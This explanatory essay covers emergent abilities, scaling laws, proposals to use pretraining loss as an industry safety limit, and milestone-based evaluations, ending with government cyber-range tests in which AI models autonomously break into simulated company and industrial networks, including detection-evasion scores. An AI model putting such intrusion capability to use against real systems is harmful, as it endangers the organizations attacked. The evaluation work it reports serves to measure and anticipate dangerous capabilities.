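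Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so for a more realistic test Zhao and colleagues started with a trained model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters. They randomised its final layers 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of web text and 10% MMLU-style questions. The resulting models formed two clusters, one scoring close to 0% on MMLU and the other 25% or more. Log-loss on the exam also formed two clusters. With 1.5 billion parameters, every run was in the upper cluster. But guessing gives 25%, and the models near zero had failed to answer in the required format. The clusters therefore differed mainly in the ability to take a multiple-choice test, which makes it more likely that format also contributed to the tipping points that Du and colleagues found.

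### How many small steps make a smooth curve

Log-loss can fall smoothly even when individual skills appear abruptly, if there are enough of them. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, or quanta, which it learns in order of how often they help predict the training text. The network may learn each one suddenly, but each affects only a small share of tokens.

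A toy sum shows how this works. Suppose that half of all tokens require skill 1, a sixth require skill 2, a twelfth require skill 3, and in general a share 1/(k(k+1)) require skill k. These shares add up to 1. A token costs a penalty of 1 if the model lacks the skill and nothing if it has it. After the model has learned the first n skills, its log-loss is the total share of the skills it still lacks:

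log-loss = 1/((n+1)(n+2)) + 1/((n+2)(n+3)) + … = 1/(n+1)

| Skills learned | Log-loss on all tokens | Log-loss on tokens that require skill 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 49 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 199 | 0.005 | 0 |

Learning skill 100 lowers the overall log-loss by 1%, too little to notice on a graph, but log-loss on the tokens that require the skill drops from 1 to 0. Both measurements use the same continuous metric, and the overall curve is smooth only because it averages over many skills. Partial credit would not reveal skill 100 any earlier, because the model learns it all at once.

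Real log-loss falls much more slowly than in this example, but the curve depends on the share of tokens that requires each skill. If a share k^−0.076 − (k+1)^−0.076 of tokens requires skill k, a model with the first n skills has a log-loss of (n+1)^−0.076. This matches the exponent in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law if the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

Michaud and colleagues automatically sorted a language model's predictions into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the power law their theory requires. Researchers still use the theory. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, builds on it to study repeated training on the same text, which adds no new rare skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but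 that loss usually falls faster over the course of training than the theory predicts.

A smooth overall curve cannot confirm the theory, because other theories imply one too. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) mentions a rival in which every underlying skill improves smoothly, and a task that needs several of them seems to jump because their success rates multiply. Researchers have to measure single skills to tell the two theories apart. In the attention study, the results for simple skills favour steps over smooth improvement.

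The best-known abrupt change is large enough to see on the overall loss curve. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" now appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. This improvement was measured on a continuous scale, as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th.

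The overall loss curve had a small bump at that point, the only place where it didn't flatten out steadily. Olsson and colleagues note that learning arithmetic would make only a tiny difference to such a curve. They also changed the networks' design so that induction could develop within a single layer. Single-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the change came earlier than it had with the original design, which is good evidence that the mechanism caused the improvement.

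*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a smaller experiment in which a network at first picked at random between two labels in its input, then suddenly reached 99.99% accuracy as induction heads formed. But Barez and colleagues also describe controlled experiments in which many heads developed induction behaviour gradually, yet their combined effect was sharp, so a sudden change in what a model can do doesn't require a sudden change in any one of its parts.

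### During training and between models

Much of this evidence concerns abruptness during a single training run, whereas Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities by comparing models of different sizes. A skill can be abrupt in one sense and not the other. Suppose a small model suddenly learns to continue numbered lists two-thirds of the way through training, and a large one suddenly learns it in the first tenth. Both finished models have the skill, so comparing them shows no jump. A skill that grows slowly throughout training can also look sudden when a company replaces an old model with one trained on 50 times as much computation.

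Users go from the old model to the new one in a single step, so the comparison between finished models is the relevant one for a release. Abrupt changes during training can affect the developer's tests. Barez and colleagues warn that if an ability can appear with a little more training, developers can learn little about the final model by testing intermediate copies. A developer who tests only a late but unfinished copy could miss the ability.

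Random seeds matter for releases too, since a company can rarely afford to train its largest model more than once. Imagine that the chance of acquiring some skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. With one run at each size, the probability that the skill first appears is 10% at the smallest size, 27% at the second, 38% at the third and 23% at the fourth. Even a forecaster who knew the smooth curve exactly could not predict which release would first have the skill. It is unclear how much the seed matters in the largest models. Barez and colleagues cite work by van der Wal and colleagues, who found that abilities generally emerge at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differ substantially.

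There is less evidence that abilities appear abruptly across model sizes on a continuous measure. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. How much the models memorised changed sharply with model size and with the biographies' share of the mixture. Below a critical share, models memorised almost nothing, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transitions also appeared in log-loss on text kept out of training.

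### What denser sampling smooths out

Widely spaced models, such as GPT-3's four sizes, can make a steep S-shaped curve look like a break. Suppose a success rate rises along a logistic curve from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in computation. Two models that differ 26-fold in computation, one on each side of the midpoint, would score 4% and 96%. With a model at every doubling of computation, no step would exceed 32 percentage points, and the rise would look continuous.

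Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes such steep but smooth transitions from both scoring effects and the formation of a new mechanism. He also describes how averaging over questions of different difficulty can mislead. If scores on easy questions fall while scores on hard ones rise, the average stays flat, then appears to jump once both improve. This can happen on a continuous metric too, so a flat average doesn't prove that nothing is changing.

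The largest sample comes from Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise. They analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition with model size on any of the twelve. But they pooled models from many developers. If each model family jumps at a different size, the pooled curve will be gradual, just as the average over seeds was in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. Their method also fits smooth curves, so a break could appear only as a steep stretch. The result is good evidence against abilities appearing at the same size in every family, but weak evidence about whether the next model in a particular family will improve suddenly.

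Du and colleagues had about 70 saved copies of each of two models and nearly 60 of a third, so denser sampling doesn't remove the flat stretch they found. Denser sampling might turn the jumps in the attention study into steep slopes a few hundred steps long. Each training step changes a network only slightly, so almost any jump during training will look smooth if measured often enough. Whether a rise gives warning depends on how slow it is compared with the time between tests of the model.

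Gradual progress may also be visible inside a network while its behaviour stays the same. In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early on but learns to handle new ones much later, and quite suddenly. Researchers studied networks that had learned a form of addition and found that the mechanism for solving new sums had been growing steadily while performance on those sums had yet to improve. However, they worked out what to measure by reverse-engineering the fully trained network.

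### How much of the original list do metrics explain?

The metric explanation works best for GPT-3's arithmetic, where rescoring the same outputs made much of the jump disappear. Even there, Berti and colleagues object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted some accuracies on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. They also consider the cut-off in the BIG-Bench search too strict. For example, four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on the measure of suddenness, below the 100 needed to count as emergent.

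Zhao and colleagues write that 8% of the BIG-Bench jumps remain emergent, but that figure is apparently just the remainder after subtracting the 92% that appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grade. The share of genuine jumps could be higher or lower, because a jump that first appeared under an all-or-nothing metric can remain after rescoring, as the one on MMLU did, and a jump that appeared under partial credit can still come from the scoring. Berti and colleagues list four tasks that jumped despite partial credit, including naming chemical elements and translating French into English. The evidence for the French task includes a sudden rise in BLEU, a metric that can change abruptly when the error rate changes little.

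All-or-nothing scoring probably exaggerated most of the original jumps and fully explains some of them. A smaller number have held up on continuous measures, and Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. No precise share is available, and most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have never been checked for an internal mechanism that would explain a real jump.

Researchers don't yet know whether dangerous abilities appear abruptly on continuous measures. They have found jumps on these measures in tasks such as copying digits, adding long numbers and answering exam questions, but none of these experiments tested hacking or deception. In the toy model, an ability that draws on many skills could develop gradually or abruptly. If each new skill lets a model break into a few more systems, its success rate rises gradually. But if a particular attack requires skills 10,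 50 and 100, the model fails every time until it learns skill 100, even though it learned the other two long before. Du and colleagues caution that larger models will not necessarily reach new tipping points. If they do, there may be little warning, because according to Barez and colleagues, researchers have so far found nearly all the early signs of such transitions by examining saved copies of a model after the ability had appeared.

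## Does falling loss show which abilities will come next?

Developers can forecast a model's log-loss before they train it. To predict its abilities, they also need a rule for predicting success on particular tasks from loss. Researchers have found such rules for some tests, mostly ones that weaker models already pass some of the time, but nobody has shown how to forecast an ability that no model has yet displayed. The problem became more important in practice in November 2026, when OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies use loss to decide when to hold back.

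### The trouble with wrong answers

Scores on multiple-choice exams are hard to forecast, even though they depend on only a few probabilities. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2023 paper on metrics, investigated the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They traced each score back to the probabilities behind it, using five families of models and twelve well-known exams. The log-probability of the correct answer was closely related to training computation. Each further step in calculating the score weakened that relationship, because the score also depends on how much probability the model gives to the particular wrong answers on offer.

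Suppose a small model and two possible larger ones answer the same four-option question. Each model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't among the options.

| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two together | Loss on correct option | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Large, version A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Large, version B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.61 | 1 |

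Both larger models have the same loss on the correct option, which a scaling law could have predicted exactly, but only version B gets the mark. Version A has learned that two of the answers are silly but has come to favour the tempting wrong answer over the correct one, as a student might halfway through a course.

Partial credit doesn't remove the difficulty. The Brier score changes continuously, but it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, so a forecaster would have to predict those too. A metric can therefore be continuous and still be hard to forecast, which qualifies the metric explanation. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest it may be possible to find scaling laws for the wrong options. The problem doesn't arise when a model writes out an answer by sampling from its own probabilities, because the chance of a correct answer then doesn't depend on how the remaining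 probability is divided among the wrong ones.

### Forecasting from weaker models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used the scores of about 100 public models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code instead of log-loss. Three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in those scores, and the first roughly measured general ability. Within a family of models, ability on this scale rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Some families gained more ability than others from the same computation, but the common scale let the researchers plot them all on one graph.

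For each harder task, they then fitted an S-shaped curve to the weaker models only and checked it against the stronger ones. In one set of forecasts, the weaker models had used no more training computation than Meta's smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters. The curves correctly predicted where performance would rise on several tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities, including arithmetic and unscrambling words. The same method used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict its performance as an agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions to complete a task. Having many models helped because it left smaller gaps between them along the curve.

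Forecasts that do start from loss usually predict the loss on a task's correct answers and then convert it into a score, so errors in the first stage carry over into the second. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that a direct formula extrapolated better. They tested it on models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that, when the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed fixed, success on many tasks followed

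−ln(success) ≈ A / C^α

where C is training computation and A and α are positive constants for each task. This is the exact-match formula of Schaeffer and colleagues in another guise, because there −ln(success) equals n × loss, and loss follows a power law. Suppose a tenfold increase in computation takes a model from 1% to 5%. The formula then predicts 14% after the next tenfold increase and 28% after the one following, so somebody who noticed the first small rise would have fair warning of the rest.

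Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that scores scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

All of these methods forecast performance on a given test, so someone has to name the ability first. None of them produces a list of abilities from a value of log-loss. They also work best when some weaker models already do better than guessing on the test, which isn't the case in the flat stretches that Du and colleagues found.

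### OpenAI's loss history

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity or, equivalently, log-loss. He acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures lets competitors see where the company stands, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent.

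The figures are for base models, which have only been through pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. Developers then train these models further, including with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. The published curve does not show what this later training adds. The curve covers 13 models. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), OpenAI measured all of them on one fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had held out of their training. OpenAI's staff already valued this code as a test. In a conversation excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, one of them says that they know it "is not out there", so a model cannot do well on it by memorising it from the internet.

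The chart shows "log-perplexity", another name for log-loss. Pachocki also links levels of loss to abilities, and the other columns below convert his figures to perplexity and bits.

| Log-loss | Perplexity | Bits per token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 | GPT-4 |
| near 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 | New mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 0.98 to 1.01 | Further transformative abilities (expected) |

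The column of bits reflects an old result in information theory, that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. If a model gives a token probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor makes smaller files. At the level where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, a model would need about one bit per token. On average, it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Nothing in the mathematics makes one bit a threshold for any ability.

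The differences between the rows look small. A drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) from 40% to 47%. Over that range, OpenAI's models went from GPT-4, which wrote passable essays and made mistakes in long sums, to systems that prove new theorems. A reader could not have predicted this change in abilities from the two losses alone.

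Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose GPT-4's tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the model's total penalty is 910. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens, a model with the same total penalty will have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91, and will look considerably worse. Such an error could hide real progress after GPT-4, but it could hardly produce the chart's most striking feature, which comes two years later.

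### Why did loss start to fall faster?

Cotra and colleagues fit two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out its newest internal model. Log-loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the method, and METR gives a range of four to ten times, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

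The earlier line averages over an uneven decline. It falls by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, slightly less than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was little better by this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, although the larger GPT-4.5 had done better than either. The decline resumed with GPT-5.3.

A forecaster who had extended the earlier line would have been badly wrong about loss itself, even without trying to predict abilities. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one. This is consistent with the scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and computation, not to time. Sebastian Raschka, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), asks for the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help show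 how much of the recent fall came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

The acceleration may be partly an artefact of the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. Ord's more specific objection is that recent models have trained with more focus on code, so they might have become better at predicting OpenAI's code than at anything else.

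In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Vladimir Ivanov measured the loss of base models with public parameters on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data. Models that predicted one mixture well generally predicted the others well too, and his main results were nearly the same whichever mixture he used. This weakens Ord's objection but does not refute it, because the models came from other developers, and OpenAI may have changed its training data more sharply than they did.

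Anthropic's figures are better evidence of a real change. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic used different data, so a quirk of OpenAI's codebase cannot explain both curves.

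If the acceleration is real, it could come from a backlog of earlier improvements. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. Improvements to pretraining may have accumulated during those years and then gone into a few models in quick succession. This would fit METR's observation that part of the contrast between the companies may arise because OpenAI's curve was rather flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. If this explanation is right, the fast decline should slow again once the backlog is used up.

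The more consequential possibility is that AI systems are now speeding up the research that improves their successors, in which case the decline could continue or steepen. This fits the two curves, since both companies could have benefited in the same year. But any other change that reached both companies, such as more computing power for experiments, would fit them too. The loss figures aren't enough to distinguish these causes. Records of which improvements went into each model, and how long people had been working on them, would be better evidence.

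### Two measures that disagree

Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, nor METR's own index shows a break at the time of the sevenfold acceleration in loss. If lower loss brings greater ability, both should show one.

The opposite had happened two years earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. This was around the introduction of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Anthropic's scores show a similar break only in late 2025. He suspects that both breaks have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in 2024 while its index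 sped up, whereas two years later its loss fell faster without a similar change in the index.

In a research note of 5 December 2026, summarised by Techkoll, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible explanation. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they can use additional output tokens. A model that can plan, check its work and go back over a mistake gains a lot from 10,000 tokens of working, while another may only ramble. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reward this second skill, which a base model's loss doesn't measure. According to the note, the balance between the two skills has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

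The hypothesis easily explains 2024, but it needs a further assumption to explain 2026. If loss contributes to ability and began to fall seven times as fast, the index should have accelerated, unless gains from using output tokens slowed at about the same time or loss now contributes rather little. The note is tentative, and METR says such notes get less review than its research reports.

Kaplan's article supports the general idea. Techkoll reports that Kaplan found large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved scores on measures such as the Epoch index but barely changed loss, and that loss therefore misses much of what makes models capable. Loss and ability can also improve together. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), points to an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 that had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored markedly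 higher on overall ability than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

### Labels added afterwards

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, made the most pointed objection to OpenAI's chart. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on its vertical axis. Everybody can now see that new mathematics lies near 0.76, but only after the fact, and nobody derived that position from the loss.

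The essayist Gwern Branwen had made a similar argument about GPT-3 in 2021. People who believed in smooth trends had pointed out that GPT-3's perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, was roughly what one would expect from earlier models. Gwern replied that GPT-3's impact had "nothing whatsoever to do with" that number. He argued that people were surprised because the model could do new tasks from a few examples in its input, and that nothing about a score of 0.80 bits per character indicated that a model would be useful when one scoring 0.90 was largely useless. He added that researchers at OpenAI may have had faith in scaling, but they could not have said years ahead at what size the interesting behaviour would start.

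Yudkowsky's wording is a little unfair to outsiders, who could not have made predictions on an axis that OpenAI kept private until November 2026. OpenAI's staff could have made them. In the conversation about GPT-4.5, one of them says that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". He was sincerely confident in the trend, but he also conceded that he could not say what it would bring.

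There is evidence that lower loss goes with better overall performance. A 2024 study of public language models of different sizes and designs found that average benchmark scores in each area studied rose almost in a straight line as the models got better at compressing text. The correlation between scores and the number of bits needed to encode the text was about −0.95. Raschka also finds it striking how well OpenAI's loss figures track the performance people perceive in real use. Ivanov could predict the Epoch scores of 19 reasoning models quite accurately from each model's release date and its base model's loss, which together accounted for 90% of the variation.

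These results concern averages over many tests, while Yudkowsky and Gwern are talking about particular abilities, so the results and their claims can both be right. A doctor who knows a child's age can estimate the size of her vocabulary well and still have no idea which word she will learn next. Similarly, the loss curve gives useful information about a general increase in what AI can do, but very little about whether the next model will be able to break into a bank's network unaided.

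Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is at least a forecast. But "transformative" is so vague that an optimist and a pessimist could both claim to have been right when a model reaches that range. A better test would name a task that no current model can do, the loss at which a model will first succeed, and the success rate at that loss. If OpenAI or anyone else published twenty such predictions and most came true, Yudkowsky's objection would be much weaker.

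### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki's proposal doesn't depend on such precise forecasts. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Loss would serve as a proxy for a model's general power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes the field will agree on such limits, and Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity "a natural metric" for them.

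Limits on loss have a clear advantage over the more familiar limits on training computation. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, they can train a much stronger model under a computation limit, but a loss limit still stops them at the same loss. Developers can also measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before they train the model for particular tasks. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that it can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

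His largest doubt about using loss as a limit is that a company at the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning with little change in their loss, as the capability indexes illustrate. Ivanov tried to measure how much progress this allows. Among his 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, the Epoch score rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best models with public parameters over the same period. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI development. He isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading companies, which a cap might slow by less if it drove them to put all their effort into the remaining methods.

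A common limit also needs a common scale, which does not currently exist. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that this makes only the shapes of the two published curves comparable, not their heights. A loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's codebase has no known equivalent at Anthropic. A shared set of test text would solve this if everyone corrected for differences between tokenizers and nobody trained on the text. It is hard to share text and also keep it out of training, and OpenAI's codebase is useful as a test because other people don't have it. An independent organization could keep the text secret and run the measurements itself, as examination boards do.

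Companies might also be tempted to make their models look worse than they are. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, because −ln 0 is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable in every other respect. An inspector would notice that trick, but there may be subtler ones.

Even with an honest common scale, somebody has to decide how far apart to set the limits. If companies stopped often enough and tested thoroughly each time, they wouldn't need to know beforehand what each new level of loss would bring. At the pace of OpenAI's models since February 2026, a company would reach limits set 0.02 apart about every seven weeks. That is short compared with RAND's trial of biological attack planning, which took almost a year. But it is still long if a dangerous ability depends on a single missing skill,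 since a model could lack that skill at one limit and gain it well before the next.

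## Do partial-credit scores predict success on dangerous tasks?

Log-loss averages over all kinds of text, so testers who want warning of a particular danger usually build a task that resembles it and give the model credit for partial progress. A model that gets halfway through a simulated break-in, for example, scores higher than one that never gets started, though both fail. Testers may count the stages a model completes, measure how much help it needs, or test it on separate parts of the task and calculate how often it would complete the whole. In 2026, some of these scores rose well before a model first succeeded outright, while others barely changed.

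### From steps to the whole task

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model has to complete all of them. If its chance of completing each step is 90%, it completes the whole task 0.9^10, or 35%, of the time. But a model can reach the same average in other ways:

| Success on the ten steps | Average per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 90% | 35% |
| 100% on five, 80% on five | 90% | 33% |
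| 100% on eight, 50% on two | 90% | 25% |
| 100% on nine, 0% on one | 90% | 0% |

For a given average score, a model is most likely to complete the whole task when it does equally well on every step. A model that averages 90% therefore completes the task at most 35% of the time, and possibly never. Progress looks most sudden when a single skill is missing. Once a new model has that skill, the average rises only from 90% to 100%, but the success rate on the whole task rises from 0% to 100%.

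Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the exact chance of completing the task if each rate comes from runs where the model has already completed the earlier steps. On a hard task few runs get that far, so testers usually start the model partway through and do the earlier steps for it. The resulting estimate can be too low or too high. Imagine a model that misunderstands its instructions in one run out of ten and then fails at everything, but otherwise makes no mistakes. Tested separately, each step has a success rate of 90%, and multiplying over ten steps gives 35%, yet the model completes 90% of its full runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step version of this example. The estimate can be too high because a model that starts at step six with everything in order may do better than one that got there by itself and left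 small mistakes behind.

### Milestones and hints, checked against real runs

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used milestones to estimate how close models were to dangerous abilities. They divided each task into stages and started the model at each stage with a human-written solution to the earlier ones. When success was rare, this method was expected to take much less compute than estimating the success rate from complete runs.

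Testing milestones separately can put a much lower limit on a model's likely success rate with the same number of attempts. If a model fails 40 complete runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence. If it instead fails ten attempts at each of four milestones, the assumptions of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues imply that it would get through all four in a row less than once in 16,000 tries. One assumption is that the model cannot skip a milestone or find another route. The risk also depends on whether the model keeps its progress after a failure. By their calculation from the same 40 failures, the chance of completing the task stays within 1% for up to 169 attempts at single milestones if each failure sends the model back to the start, but for only ten attempts if it keeps its progress.

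Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared such estimates with models' measured success rates. They chose ten tasks whose steps follow naturally from one another, mostly from a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. They ran GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5 Turbo on easier tasks, 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each milestone. In one comparison, a full run counted as a success only if the model also got every milestone right in the prescribed order. The estimates in that comparison were good, and only one task's real success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval.

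In the other comparison, any correct final answer counted, and the method consistently underestimated success. Seven of the ten real rates fell outside the interval. The models could reach the answer by routes the testers had not laid out. Højmark and colleagues expect the error to be worse on complex real tasks, such as debugging a large program, which have several reasonable starting points.

For tasks where a model failed even with milestones, Phuong and colleagues measured how much help it needed. At each step the model proposed several possible actions, ranked by the probability it gave them, and a human expert took the first one that seemed to make progress. Taking the action ranked i multiplied the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i+1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. A model whose first proposal is always right would succeed every time,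 but its estimate halves at each step and falls to 1 in 1,024 after ten steps. When Højmark and colleagues tried the method, the estimates were always too low and were only weakly related to the real success rates.

Another of the DeepMind team's methods worked from a single reference solution. According to *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the method's estimates could be many orders of magnitude too low because it ignored every other way of solving the task.

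The test tasks were harmless and the models are long out of date, but most of the error comes from the methods rather than the models. A tester who trusted these estimates would also underestimate how close a model was to success, which is the more dangerous mistake.

### Thirty-two steps through a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has recorded both partial and full success on much larger tasks. Its "cyber ranges" are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

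In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Opus 4.5, from November 2025, got about as far as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that stalled at around step 11.

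The average number of steps Anthropic's models completed thus rose from about 11 to 16 and then to 22 in five months. Tracking these averages would have given a few months' warning. But anyone who expected no complete attack until the average neared 32 would have been too late, because runs vary widely and the best ones complete the attack before the average gets that high.

Complete runs were rarer than the average step counts would suggest, by a rough calculation. Suppose every step is equally hard and a run ends at the first failure. An average of 16 steps then corresponds to 95.3% success per step, and the model should finish 22% of its runs. An average of 22 corresponds to 97.6% per step and 46% of runs. The actual figures were 0 of 10 and 3 of 10. Chance could account for both shortfalls, but we would also expect them if a few steps are much harder than the rest.

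GLM-5.2, a likely example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute points out that step counts don't show whether a stalled model lacks a particular hacking skill or cannot keep a long plan going.

A single hard step can also hide a model's ability on later steps. The AI Security Institute built another range, Cooling Tower, to test attacks on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure was weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems. A month later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. The newer version also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, twice as many as before, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

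### From no runs to every run

The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences, and its designers didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while two later models succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

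The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off, no security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. These conditions limit what the result implies about a real company, but they don't explain the difference between the models. The institute says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

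Earlier partial-credit scores gave little hint of such a difference. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that Sol could already complete nearly all of The Last Ones, so a better model had little room to stand out on that range. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Sol and Astra on individual skills. Success at simulated network attacks rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra, and success at finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Success at evading detection was almost unchanged, at 51% and 52%.

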